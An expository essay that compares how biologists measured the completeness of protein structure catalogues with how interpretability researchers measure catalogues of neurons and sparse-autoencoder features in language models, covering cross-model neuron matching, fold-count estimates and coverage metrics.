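The neuron in the example would count as universal in the first row but not in the others. Biologists use a cut-off of 30% identity because proteins above it share a fold, but nobody has a comparable reason to prefer one of the cut-offs in these rows.

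Nandan and colleagues also found that ablating all the universal neurons disrupted the model's predictions far more than ablating all the others. This suggests that the few recurring neurons are important. But the others make up about 94% of the total, and it would be surprising if a model could lose them all with little harm. The result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that a catalogue can leave them out.

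### Recurrence in larger models

The GPT-2 models in those studies were small and had the same architecture. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared models from different families, with up to 30 billion parameters. It used a looser rule with no minimum correlation, in which two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart. The matching neurons are called Rosetta Neurons. Untrained networks produced hardly any matches, so the rule detects something that training creates.

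The number of Rosetta Neurons followed a power law,

R = c × Nᵅ

where N is the number of neurons in a model, c is a constant for the pair of families, and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of the total falls by 60%. The researchers found exponents in the same range for vision models. A catalogue of a larger model would therefore contain more entries that apply elsewhere, but also a larger share that don't.

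The recurring neurons were also more selective in larger models. In one test, a Rosetta Neuron from a Pythia model picked out JavaScript functions from a mix of programming languages with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A neuron that also activated on JavaScript but had no counterpart scored 0.09. This test compared only one chosen pair of neurons, but the general trend held across model families.

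Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model that has more features than neurons. In every network, each of the most important features has a neuron nearly to itself. The rest overlap in ways that differ between networks, so they have no match in other networks. If the importance of the feature ranked r falls off as 1/rᵝ, with β above 1, the number of cleanly separated features grows in proportion to N^(1/β). The measured exponents then correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

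This explanation assumes superposition, which Cammarata thinks is mostly absent. He trained one image classifier at sizes that differed by up to 300 times and could interpret its neurons at every size. A small version had one neuron for cars, while larger versions had many neurons for particular kinds of car. Two large networks might divide cars into different kinds, so many of their neurons would lack a one-to-one match even if each had a single clear function. Dravid and colleagues found that the unmatched neurons were less selective, which counts against this alternative. But for language models, they measured selectivity by how closely a neuron's output vector lines up with a few tokens. A neuron that mainly passes information to later neurons could score low and still be easy to interpret.

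Whichever explanation of Cammarata's result is right, a label from a small model may be too broad for any one neuron in a larger version. Networks may also resemble each other more in their overall organization than in their individual neurons. *Embryology of a Language Model* found the same large-scale structure in four models trained from different seeds, along with some differences that the researchers could not explain.

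### One dictionary for several models

Separately trained SAEs are hard to match because they differ even when trained on the same model. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead trained one dictionary for four language models from different families, each with around a billion parameters. The models share one list of features, but each has its own weights for detecting them and its own direction for each feature. Training usually used all four models together to select the active features about half the time, and used one model to select them for all four the other half. Each model's feature strengths also had to help reconstruct the other models' activations.

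The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variance as separate SAEs did. When 128 features were selected independently for each model on the same token, about 59 were common to all four models. A feature's activations typically had a correlation of about 0.79 between models.

Another design, in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), translates each model's activations into a common space and then trains one SAE there. When two models were given the same input, about 24 of the 32 active features in each were the same (an overlap of about 0.6, measured as the number active in both models divided by the number active in either). The overlap was just as large for a model not used to train the SAE.

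Both designs push the models towards common features, so the agreement is partly built in. Ognev and colleagues answer this objection by freezing the dictionary and attaching new models to it. A model from another laboratory, released after the dictionary was finished, did about as well with it as with its own SAE, and so did a fine-tuned version of one of the original four. However, the researchers still trained each new model's weights to pick the features that the original models had picked. The experiment shows that one vocabulary can describe several models, but not that each model would have yielded this vocabulary by itself.

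The labels carried over between models better than the effects did. Ognev and colleagues scored each label for clarity (how reliably text that fits the label activates the feature) and faithfulness (how well steering the feature produces what the label describes). A feature with a clear label in one model usually had a clear one in the others, with a correlation of 0.93 between the scores. For faithfulness, the correlation was only 0.37. Features in different models can evidently activate on the same thing but have different effects when steered.

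### What a description is worth on the next model

GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons. If someone described them all and then retrained the network from another seed, about 2,100 of the described neurons would have a counterpart in the new network, assuming the 5.7% rate holds. Running both models on the same text is enough to find those 2,100, and they may be the most important neurons, but the other descriptions would have no clear use. The PSI did much better, since each of its first structures stood for 144 proteins.

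Describing one part is much more useful for fine-tuned models. A popular open model can have thousands of fine-tuned versions, and one catalogue of its neurons could serve as a first draft for them all. These versions are the closest equivalent to a protein family because they descend from the same model and researchers can match their neurons without describing them first.

A shared dictionary could extend some of this saving to unrelated models, but so far few good labels have transferred this way. In tests by Ognev and colleagues, only about 17% of shared labels were clear in at least one model. A safety team that wants to switch off a deception feature in a new model would still have to test its effects in that model, much as a drug designer needs the structure of the actual target.

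## When a catalogue counts as complete

Since one solved structure can stand for a whole family, biologists could hope to cover a genome without solving every protein in it. To say how far they had got, they had to decide what to count. They have used four main standards:

- **Every fold.** The collection has at least one example of each fold in nature.
- **Every family.** It has a solved member of each protein family, at some stated cut-off for how alike the relatives must be.
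- **A set share of a proteome.** A proteome is the full set of proteins that an organism's genome encodes. The solved structures and the models built from them cover, say, 90% of it.
- **Every known sequence.** Each protein in a sequence database has a structure, either solved or predicted.

A collection's completeness depends on whether we count proteins or families. Suppose 90 of an organism's 100 proteins belong to one family and the other 10 each belong to a different family. A single structure from the large family covers 90% of the proteome but only 1 of the 11 families.

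### How many folds there are

Nobody has a list of nature's folds, so biologists have had to estimate the number. In the early 1990s, Cyrus Chothia, a pioneer in comparing protein structures, put it at about 1,000. His method, which *Progress towards mapping the universe of protein folds* (2004) describes, treats the solved proteins as a random sample of all proteins. In simplified form,

number of folds = k / (a × b)

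where k is the number of known folds, a is the share of sequences in a database that have a relative of known structure, and b is the share of newly discovered sequences that have a relative in the database. If k is 100, a is 1/4 and b is 1/3, the known folds account for one in twelve new sequences, so the estimate is 1,200.

This method wrongly assumes that all folds are equally common. In the CATH database in 2004, 54 folds (less than 7% of the total) accounted for 76% of the domain families with a known fold. Many other folds had only one family each.

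Later estimates allowed for this unevenness in different ways and varied widely. *Estimating the total number of protein folds* (1999) put the number in nature at about 2,000, many of them extremely rare. Wolf, Grishin and Koonin (2000), in *Estimating the number of protein folds and families from complete genome data*, estimated about 1,000. Coulson and Moult divided folds into three classes: 9 superfolds, each shared by very many families; up to 400 folds, each shared by a moderate number of families; and some 10,000 folds, each belonging to a single small family. They thought biologists probably already knew the folds of 80% of the families in the first two classes.

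*Progress towards mapping the universe of protein folds* adds an estimate of its own that is easy to follow. It sets aside the 54 most common folds, on the assumption that biologists have already found all the folds of this kind. The other families of known structure numbered 22,491 and had 759 folds between them. Another 114,695 families had no known structure. If these have folds at the same rate, they should add

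(114,695 / 22,491) × 759 ≈ 3,871

new folds, for a total of 3,871 + 759 + 54 = 4,684. This is probably too low for nature as a whole, because the data came from only 120 genomes and the calculation left out sequences with no known relatives.

The answer also depends on the definition of a fold. Bordin, Sillitoe and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing Evolution Through Protein Structures*, counted about 1,300 known folds and praised Chothia's foresight, but conceded that biologists still argue over the definition. *Piecing Together the History of Protein Folds From a Fragmented Evolutionary Record* gives figures of up to seven thousand, but the highest is CATH's count of superfamilies, which are a finer division than folds.

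Evolution has not produced every fold that is physically possible. *Exploration of novel αβ-protein folds through de novo design* describes proteins designed to have eight folds that nobody had seen in nature, and all eight designs folded much as planned. The same design rules allow more than 10,000 other folds. A complete set of folds therefore has to mean the folds that evolution happened to produce and keep, and no physical theory gives their number.

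### Sixteen thousand structures

The families were a more practical target. In *Completeness in structural genomics* (2001), Vitkup and colleagues calculated that about 16,000 well-chosen structures would give 90% coverage, a seventh of the number needed if laboratories chose proteins at random. *Structural Genomics at the National Synchrotron Light Source* (Rajashankar, Chance and colleagues, 2001) states that this figure was based on a cut-off of 30% sequence identity and included the proteins in cell membranes, which are especially hard to crystallize.

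Random choice is wasteful because it keeps returning to the large families. If a family makes up a share p of all proteins, the chance that n random picks all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If laboratories picked proteins at random, a family that makes up one in 10,000 proteins would still have about a 37% chance of being missed after 10,000 picks. By then, they would have solved about 100 structures from a family that makes up 1% of proteins. If they chose proteins deliberately, they would need only one structure per family.

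The PSI's 9,400 or so structures were well short of 16,000. Other laboratories' structures also counted towards the total, but the number of families was growing meanwhile. In 2004, *Progress towards mapping the universe of protein folds* counted about 205,000 families at a cut-off of 35% identity. Roughly 165,000 of them still needed a structure before biologists could build good models of every member. That is ten times the 2001 target, though part of the difference is that the 2004 figure is for covering all the families instead of 90%. Covering the last few per cent takes many more structures, because each of the smallest families needs its own.

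### The 2007 dispute

The panel that assessed the PSI in 2007 drew on an analysis of more than 10 million protein sequences, which fell into about 300,000 clusters.

| Year | Families or clusters | How alike the members are | Share with a known structure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4,000–7,000 (estimated) | Significant sequence conservation | About 20% | Wolf and colleagues |
| 2004 | 205,000 | 35% identity | At least 20% | *Progress towards mapping the universe of protein folds* |
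| 2007 | 300,000 | 40–70% similarity | About 3% | NIGMS |

The three counts used different rules, so the table exaggerates the growth. But the NIGMS panel had good reason to worry about the last row. It roughly estimated that only about 10,000 of the clusters contained a protein of known structure, and that the PSI had contributed about 15% of those. That is about 1,500 clusters, or half a per cent of the total. The number of families was also rising almost as fast as the number of sequences, and the panel called full coverage "an unattainable goal".

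It also blamed the PSI for choosing this goal. The programme first looked for representatives of each fold, a task that seemed nearly finished by 2007. When it changed its target to families at 30% identity, the task became open-ended, because every newly sequenced genome added more families.

Berg, the institute's director, replied that most of the new families had only one or a few known members, and that most new sequences belonged to already known families. A programme that worked through the large families could therefore cover much of the sequence data and still leave most families without a structure.

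Figures from the same year support him. *Towards a comprehensive structural coverage of completed genomes* found that 49.2% of 2.2 million sequences had at least one domain matching a CATH family, which means the structure of at least part of each of those sequences was known. Its method recognized much more distant relatives than the clustering did, which is one reason its figure is so much higher than 3%.

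However, the same study shows the limits of Berg's reply. About 23% of all domains had no recognizable relatives, so solving the structure of one would not help with any other protein. Another 18.5% were poor candidates for the production lines because of features such as stretches that cross a membrane. Coverage of sequences could therefore become substantial, as Berg argued, but the panel was right that coverage of families could not become complete.

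### After AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a prediction program, eventually supplied most of the structures that the structural genomics production lines could not. Its database has more than 214 million predicted structures, covering the vast majority of the sequences that UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences, contained in 2021. Measured against all known sequences, the catalogue went from very incomplete to nearly complete.

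By other standards the catalogue still has gaps. According to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, the number of human proteins with no structural information fell from 5,027 to 29, and the share of amino acids in human proteins with structural coverage rose from 48% to 76%. Almost every human protein now has at least a partial structure, but 24% of the amino acids are still uncovered. Many of these are probably in disordered regions, which have no single structure to find.

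The database also left out some known sequences. Lau and colleagues note that it lacked about 5.3 million viral sequences and many very long proteins, which they estimate contain 50 to 61 million domains. Bordin and colleagues mention another collection, ten times the size of UniProt, of sequences gathered directly from soil, seawater and similar environments.

A full catalogue can also go out of date. In *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) compared the database's human entries with the June 2025 release of UniProt and found that 631 of 20,504, or about 3%, no longer matched. Biologists had corrected some of these sequences and withdrawn others. For zebrafish the mismatch was 47%, mainly because curators had removed thousands of obsolete or redundant entries. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes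 an update that brought the predictions back into line with UniProt after several years' delay.

With so many structures, biologists could return to the question of folds. Lau and colleagues found nearly 365 million domains in the database for their Encyclopedia of Domains. They report that 77% of the non-redundant ones resemble a known superfamily. The others could be new, very distant relatives of known domains, or bad predictions. After filtering, 7,427 clusters of ordinary-looking domains and 6,433 of highly symmetrical ones remained as candidates for new folds. Over a quarter of the 7,427 consisted of a single sequence, so if these new folds are real, many of them are rare.

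In *CATH v4.4*, Waman, Bordin and colleagues (2024) report that the number of folds in CATH rose from 1,349 to 2,078. Of the 729 additions, 250 came from experimental structures and 479 from the Encyclopedia's candidates. The 479 remain hypothetical until a laboratory confirms them, and curators had classified only this small part of the 13,860 candidate clusters. The experimental count is also uncertain, because adding 250 to the original 1,349 gives 1,599 folds, but a table in the same paper gives 1,472.

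### Five measures for a network

Interpretability researchers also have several ways to say how complete a catalogue is. Four of them apply mainly to the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the last applies to neurons:

- **Reconstruction error:** how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones.
- **Performance kept:** how well the model still predicts text when its activations are replaced by the rebuilt ones.
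- **Known concepts found:** the share of a list of concepts for which the dictionary has a feature.
- **Unexplained remainder:** what is left of the activations after subtracting the rebuilt ones, and whether it contains further features.
- **Neurons described:** the share of neurons with a description that has passed a test.

Researchers also report how many of a dictionary's features are ever active. As Shi and colleagues point out, this count measures how much of the dictionary is in use. It is not evidence that those features belong to the model.

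**Reconstruction error.** Researchers usually convert the error into explained variance:

V = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an activation vector, ĥ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it, and h̄ is the average of the activation vectors. V is 1 if the dictionary reconstructs every vector perfectly and 0 if it does no better than using h̄ in place of every vector.

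This figure can be misleading when one direction dominates the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found models in which a single direction carries up to 99.9% of the variance. One SAE explained 99.96% of the total but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Suppose the dominant direction carries 99.88% of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it perfectly. If the SAE misses a third of the remaining 0.12%, it misses only 0.04% of the total.

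Plascencia's synthetic test showed that a good reconstruction doesn't require well-chosen features either, and there is similar evidence from a real language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts of the SAEs held at or near random values. These explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs, and the descriptions of their features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90. One version kept a cosine of at least 0.8 between each feature's direction and its random starting direction. Under that limit, a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, so the features in this version were not purely random. The experiment still shows how little these scores depend on finding the right directions.

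**Performance kept.** Researchers run the model with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones and measure its prediction loss, L. One common way to express the result is

P = (L_none − L_rebuilt) / (L_none − L_full)

where L_full is the loss of the intact model and L_none is its loss when the activations are removed altogether. If the three losses are 3.0 for the intact model, 3.2 with the rebuilt activations and 10 with none, P is 6.8/7, or 97%. The score is high partly because removing a whole layer's activations does so much damage. An increase in loss from 3.0 to 3.2 could still make the model noticeably worse.

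An advantage of this measure is that it depends on what the network does with its activations. But it also favours common features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information relevant to prediction, so a dictionary could lose many of its rarer features and still score well. The dominant direction also affects this measure. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations with that direction removed, then added it back afterwards. With the same number of active features, these SAEs damaged the model up to 44% less.

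One way to test whether a catalogue is complete is to check how many known concepts it includes. In the best-known test of this kind, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers looked for features that stood for particular London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs, but the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text.

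The test shows that even a very wide dictionary can leave out information the model contains. It can't measure what share of the model's concepts the dictionary covers, because the researchers chose the list. A network might also represent a borough by combining features for London, local government and a part of the city, in which case no single feature is missing.

Synthetic data avoids both problems, because the researcher decides what the features are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 known features, many of them nested or correlated as concepts in language are. They recommend testing SAEs only 4,096 latents wide because, they argue, dictionaries for real language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. No design they tested recovered the features perfectly. The design that matched the true features best reconstructed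 the data poorly, while another improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features without learning the features themselves.

Their main score for recovery pairs each learned direction with a different true one and averages the cosines:

M = (1 / min(n, N)) × (sum of |cos| over the pairs)

Here n is the dictionary width and N is the true number of features. With n = 4,096 and N = 16,384, a dictionary could score a perfect 1 and still lack 12,288 features, three-quarters of the total. The score therefore measures how accurate the entries are. Measuring coverage would require dividing by N, which nobody knows for a real model.

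A dictionary can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, giving each SAE the correct width and average number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all from among the most common. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

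The most common features accounted for most of the variance. In this test, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to about 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore produce about 55% of all the activity, and a dictionary with only those features would have most of what a good reconstruction requires. The remaining 29% of the variance can contain more than nine-tenths of the features, so its size is a poor guide to how many features are in it.

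In a separate test where all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. Another design, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. These results show that explained variance can't distinguish SAEs that miss most features from those that don't, though they don't show that every SAE misses most features.

**The number of neurons described** is the one measure with a total that doesn't depend on the researcher. Because that total is known, researchers can test the descriptions of 400 randomly chosen neurons and estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share would pass across the whole model. They can't do the same for features, because they can sample randomly from a dictionary of features but not from everything the network represents.

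How complete a catalogue is still depends on the pass mark for descriptions. Paulo and Belrose scored descriptions of SAE features by how well they separated 100 passages that activated a feature from 100 that did not, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average was 0.72, with a quarter of scores below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. If descriptions of neurons had the same scores, a catalogue of neurons would be 75% complete with a pass mark of 0.62 and 25% complete with one of 0.8.

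Published results for neurons don't yet include a share of this kind. The closest is Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, but that measures how many jobs a neuron has, not whether a written description passes a test. The neuron atlas's 95% accuracy is an average over descriptions, so many of them could still be poor.

### Which standards have a total

The two fields' standards correspond roughly as follows.

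| For proteins | Is the total known? | Closest measure for a network | Is the total known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fold | No | Known concepts found | Only for a chosen list or synthetic data |
| Every family | Only for a given cut-off and date | Unexplained remainder | Its size is known, but not how many features it contains |
| Share of a proteome | Yes, apart from corrections to the gene list | Neurons described | Yes |
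| Every known sequence | Yes, on a given date | Reconstruction error and performance kept | Yes, for a given body of text |

The match in the last row is closer than it looks. A sequence database contains only what biologists have sequenced so far, and the activations used to test an SAE come from whatever text the researcher happened to run through the model. Coverage of either can be nearly perfect and then fall when someone adds unfamiliar material.

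The second row is the loosest match. Biologists can count the protein families with no known structure because they can see the sequences. For the unexplained remainder, AI researchers have only a list of numbers for each token. To find features in that remainder, they have to train another dictionary, and then they have the same question about what that one missed.

Researchers could therefore report coverage for a catalogue of neurons much as biologists do for a proteome. For a catalogue of features, they can report how much of the activity on a particular body of text the catalogue accounts for, but not what share of all features it contains, which would require an estimate of the total.

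### Estimating the number of features

Ecologists often estimate the size of a population that they can't count. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second group to see how many have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest formula for the total:

N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and n₁₂ is the number of animals in both. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many faults remain in a program.

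Suppose two dictionaries of 10,000 features, trained from different random starting points, share 7,000 features. The first then contains 70% of the second. If the second is a random sample of the network's features, the first should contain about 70% of all of them. The total would then be 10,000 × 10,000 / 7,000, or about 14,300. The two dictionaries list 13,000 different features between them, so only about 1,300 would be left to find.

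This estimate is too low if some features are easier to find than others. Suppose the network has 8,333 common features, each with a 90% chance of appearing in any one dictionary, and 25,000 rare ones, each with a 10% chance.

| | Common features | Rare features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the network | 8,333 | 25,000 | 33,333 |
| In each dictionary | 7,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| In both dictionaries | 6,750 | 250 | 7,000 |

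The dictionaries are the same size and overlap as much as before, but the true total is more than twice the estimate. About 20,300 features are in neither dictionary, and nearly all of them are rare.

The error always goes in this direction when features differ in how easy they are to find and nothing else is wrong. If feature i has a chance qᵢ of appearing in a dictionary, independently each time, the expected size of a dictionary is N times the average of q, and the expected overlap is N times the average of q². The estimate is then roughly

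N̂ ≈ N × (average of q)² / (average of q²)

The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and the two are equal only if every feature has the same chance q. In the example, the average of q is 0.3 and the average of q² is 0.21, so the estimate is 0.3²/0.21, or about 43%, of the true number.

The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues and the rarity of the unstable features in GPT-2 are both good reasons to expect such differences in real networks.

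Two of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features, which gives an estimate of about 78,000 features in total. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in a dictionary, as this estimate assumes, about 1.3% (0.58⁸) of the features in one dictionary would be missing from all of eight others. In fact, about 35% were missing from all eight. The features clearly did not have equal chances, so 78,000 can't be a sound estimate.

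Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of entries two dictionaries have in common fell as the dictionaries got wider. If the dictionaries were random samples from a fixed population, doubling the size of both should double that share. The fall could still happen with a fixed population if the extra entries were mostly rare features that appear in few runs. It could also happen if there were no fixed population and wider dictionaries had more ways to divide up the same activations.

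In the second case, the method can overestimate the total. If two SAEs describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, there appear to be four features where the network may have two. The tagged-animal method assumes that an animal can be recognized when it is caught again, but a feature may not be recognizable from one SAE to the next.

### The same bias in counts of folds

Rare items have caused the same problem for estimates of the number of folds. *How Many Protein-Protein Interactions Types Exist in Nature?* notes that many of these estimates treat the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures, as a random sample of the structures found in nature.

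Suppose, as an extreme case, that nature has 10,000 folds, of which 100 account for 90% of all proteins and the other 9,900 share the remaining 10% equally. Biologists have found all the common folds and 100 of the rare ones. These 200 folds are only 2% of the total, but they account for about 91% of new sequences, so Chothia's formula gives an estimate of 200/0.91, or about 220 folds, instead of 10,000.

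Later methods correct for this by assuming how common the rare folds are, and much of the spread between 1,000 and 10,000 comes from those assumptions. Laboratories also tend to solve the proteins that dissolve and crystallize well, a bias these methods can't easily correct. Membrane proteins were badly under-represented as a result. If such proteins have unusual folds, extrapolating from the solved structures will miss them.

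AlphaFold can predict structures for proteins that nobody has managed to crystallize, so the Encyclopedia of Domains avoids part of this second bias. But AlphaFold was trained on solved structures, and it may be least reliable for folds missing from that training data. A laboratory can test any of the 479 hypothetical folds now in CATH by solving the structure of a protein predicted to have it.

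## How well structure has predicted function

Nearly every known protein sequence now has at least a predicted structure. The last step in structural genomics was to infer a protein's function from its structure. Biologists do this mostly by looking for features of the new structure that resemble those of a protein whose function they already know.

### Clues in and around a structure

The simplest comparison is between whole folds. A program such as Dali lays the new structure over each solved one and scores how well the chains line up. Related proteins keep their fold after their sequences have drifted apart, so this comparison can find relatives that a sequence search misses. Nadzirin and Firdaus-Raih (2012), in *Proteins of Unknown Function in the Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, counted proteins with a Dali score above 20 as definite relatives and those with a score between 8 and 20 as probable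 ones.

Biologists can also search for a matching active site. The Midwest Center for Structural Genomics (MCSG), one of the PSI's four large centres, used a program called ProFunc for this. As *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG* explains, the program works in four steps:

1. It breaks the new structure into several hundred templates, each made of three amino acids that lie within 5 ångströms of one another.
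2. It discards templates with more than one water-repelling amino acid, because these are usually buried inside the protein.
3. It searches a representative set of solved structures for the same three amino acids in the same arrangement.
4. It scores each hit by how similar the surroundings are.

The method relies on active sites changing less than the rest of a protein during evolution. One of the MCSG's proteins, BC2332, comes from *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium that can cause food poisoning. The protein's sequence gave no clue to its function. ProFunc matched it to diphtheria toxin and, less certainly, to toxins from two other bacteria. The matching amino acids included some that carry out the toxins' chemical reactions. The MCSG's researchers inferred from the match alone that BC2332 has a very similar function.

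Small molecules bound to a protein are another clue to its function. About 65% of PSI structures contain a molecule or ion besides water, according to *Ligands in PSI structures* (Kumar, Chiu and colleagues, 2010). The proteins had picked up most of the biologically relevant ones inside the host cell, but chemicals added in the laboratory can also help. In one protein, a sulphate ion sat where a phosphate group would normally go, which supported the protein's label as a phosphatase, an enzyme that removes phosphate groups. An ion is a better clue if it was not in the crystallization solution. Only 20% of the structures with zinc came from solutions with a zinc salt, compared with 77% for calcium, so a zinc ion is more likely than a calcium ion to be a natural part of the protein.

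Neighbouring genes can suggest what a bacterial protein does, because bacteria often keep the genes for one task side by side. Lee, Kim and Cho, in *Structural modeling and biochemical characterization of MSMEG_0748, a MoxR ATPase*, studied a protein whose gene lies near those for an enzyme that processes carbon monoxide. AlphaFold's predicted structure resembled a family of enzymes that split ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, but only the neighbouring genes suggested a link to carbon monoxide. In the laboratory, the protein split ATP and bound to the product of a neighbouring gene. The researchers concluded that the two proteins probably work together to help finish the carbon monoxide enzyme.

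### MJ0577

The best-known early test of the method involved MJ0577, a protein of unknown function from *Methanococcus jannaschii*, a microbe that lives at very high temperatures. A group at Berkeley published its structure in 1998. The crystal contained ATP bound to the protein, which suggested that MJ0577 could be an ATPase (an enzyme that splits ATP) or a molecular switch that behaves differently when ATP is attached.

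The Berkeley group then tested MJ0577 in the laboratory. Matarredona, García-Bonete and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the structural landscape of universal stress proteins in Archaea*, report that the protein split almost no ATP alone, but that ATP was split when an extract of *M. jannaschii* cells was present. This is consistent with a switch that needs another molecule from the cell. The Berkeley group regarded the prediction as confirmed and concluded that structures could reveal molecular functions on a large scale, a basic premise of structural genomics.

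The experiment supported a claim about what MJ0577 binds and a weaker claim about what it does with that molecule. It did not identify MJ0577's partner or what the switch controls. In the Gene Ontology's terms, the structure had suggested a molecular function but no biological process.

Biologists later placed MJ0577 in a large family called the universal stress proteins, which help cells survive starvation, heat and other harsh conditions. By 2013, the family had 26 solved structures. Tkaczuk, Shumilin and colleagues (2013) found in *Structural and functional insight into the universal stress protein family* that structural genomics centres had determined more than three-quarters of these structures and published nothing further about them. The extra structures showed that some members of the family bind ATP and others, with much the same fold, do not. The precise functions were still unknown,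 and Matarredona and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the function of MJ0577 is still unknown.

Experiments have revealed more about the function of a related protein from another heat-loving microbe. *SaUspA, the Universal Stress Protein of Sulfolobus acidocaldarius* reports that this protein stimulates a phosphatase and plays a part in growth at high salinity. ATP strengthens the interaction between the two proteins, so SaUspA seems to be the kind of switch that the Berkeley group suggested. But biologists learned this by finding the protein's partner and by deleting its gene to see how this affected the cells.

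A second protein from *M. jannaschii*, Mj0226, is better evidence for the method. Most of its fold was new, but one part resembled proteins that bind nucleotides, the group of molecules that includes ATP. In laboratory tests, Hwang, Chung and colleagues (1999), in *Structure-based identification of a novel NTPase from Methanococcus jannaschii*, found that the protein efficiently splits two unusual nucleotides, XTP and ITP, but not the standard ones. The structure narrowed the search to nucleotides but did not show which ones the protein splits, so testing only ATP would have missed the activity.

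### What each count accepts as a function

The two sides of the 2007 dispute over the PSI described much the same structures very differently. The NIGMS panel found an "almost complete lack of insight into function" from most of them. Berg, the institute's director, replied that about 35% had a function assigned by experiment and another 45% had one assigned by computer. Later counts were higher.

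| Structures | Share with a function | What counted as a function | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, 2007 | 35%, plus 45% computed | Not stated | NIGMS (Berg) |
| PSI, 2010 | About 86% | Any description without words such as "unknown" or "hypothetical" | Kumar and colleagues |
| MCSG, 2010 | 93% | Any clue from the protein's sequence | *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG* |
| MCSG, 2010 | 2% | A molecular function backed by an experiment or an author's statement | *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG* |

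The last two rows describe the same proteins. The 93% is made up of 31% with a known function, 48% with a putative one and 14% with a possible one. "Known" generally meant that a database had a specific entry for the protein, preferably one that agreed with the protein's family. "Putative" usually meant that the protein had no such entry but belonged to a family whose description mentioned a specific function. "Possible" could mean that similar sequences suggested several functions, or only a very general one. The MCSG's researchers thought that requiring the best evidence was too strict, which is reasonable because few proteins of any kind have it. But a reader who sees "annotations for more than 90%" could easily assume that someone had checked those proteins' functions.

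The 93% is also weak evidence of whether structures reveal function, because the researchers reached it with sequence methods. ProFunc's contribution is easiest to see in the other 7%, the 78 proteins for which sequences gave no clue. It suggested a function for all of them, but rated only one prediction as certain and 17 as probable. The others were "possible" matches or "long shots", and a long shot could be so weak that a search would turn up several equally good matches by chance. The certain and probable predictions cover 23% of the 78 proteins, and under 2% of all the centre's targets. These percentages somewhat understate ProFunc's value, because it also helped to choose between competing suggestions for other proteins.

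Berg and the panel could therefore both be right. Berg counted proteins with a function assigned from any source, including experiments that may have had nothing to do with the structure. The panel wanted to know what the structures had added, both about the protein's role in the organism and about its chemistry. But it gave no count, so "almost complete" is a judgement.

Labels in databases can also understate what biologists know. In May 2012, Nadzirin and Firdaus-Raih found 2,549 crystal structures in the Protein Data Bank that carried the label "unknown function". Six structural genomics centres had produced up to 69% of the uncharacterized structures. They then removed proteins in three stages:

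- 868 already had an adequate description in UniProt.
- 378 more had a sequence similar enough to that of a described protein.
- 219 more had a definite structural relative with a known function.

This left 1,084 proteins (42.5%) truly uncharacterized. Structure alone helped with 219 (about 17%) of the 1,303 proteins that reached the last stage. Including the probable relatives would have raised that to 46%, but with more mistakes among them.

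Many of the labels were out of date. One protein was still listed as unknown nine years after a laboratory had shown it to be a dehydrogenase, a common type of enzyme. For 69% of the structural matches, the matching protein entered the archive after the unknown one. This is a good argument for solving structures early, since a structure that is uninformative today may become informative when somebody studies a related protein. It is also a reason to recheck old entries, which nobody was doing systematically.

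Such matches may also mislead. In 2002, one protein in the inventory was labelled a putative kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups. Nine years later, its structural match turned out to be a lyase, which does a different kind of chemistry. The structures can't show whether one of the labels is wrong or the two proteins share a fold but not a function.

The backlog remained after the PSI ended. In 2018, *Functional classification of protein structures by local structure matching in graph representation* reported that structural genomics had produced more than 14,400 structures worldwide and that reliable functional information for them was generally lacking.

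### Predicted structures without known functions

AlphaFold greatly increased the number of structures to compare. *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe* grouped the structures in AlphaFold's database by shape into 2.30 million clusters with more than one member. About 31% of the clusters had no annotation, but they contained only 4% of the proteins. As with the coverage of families, the size of the gap depends on whether one counts groups or members.

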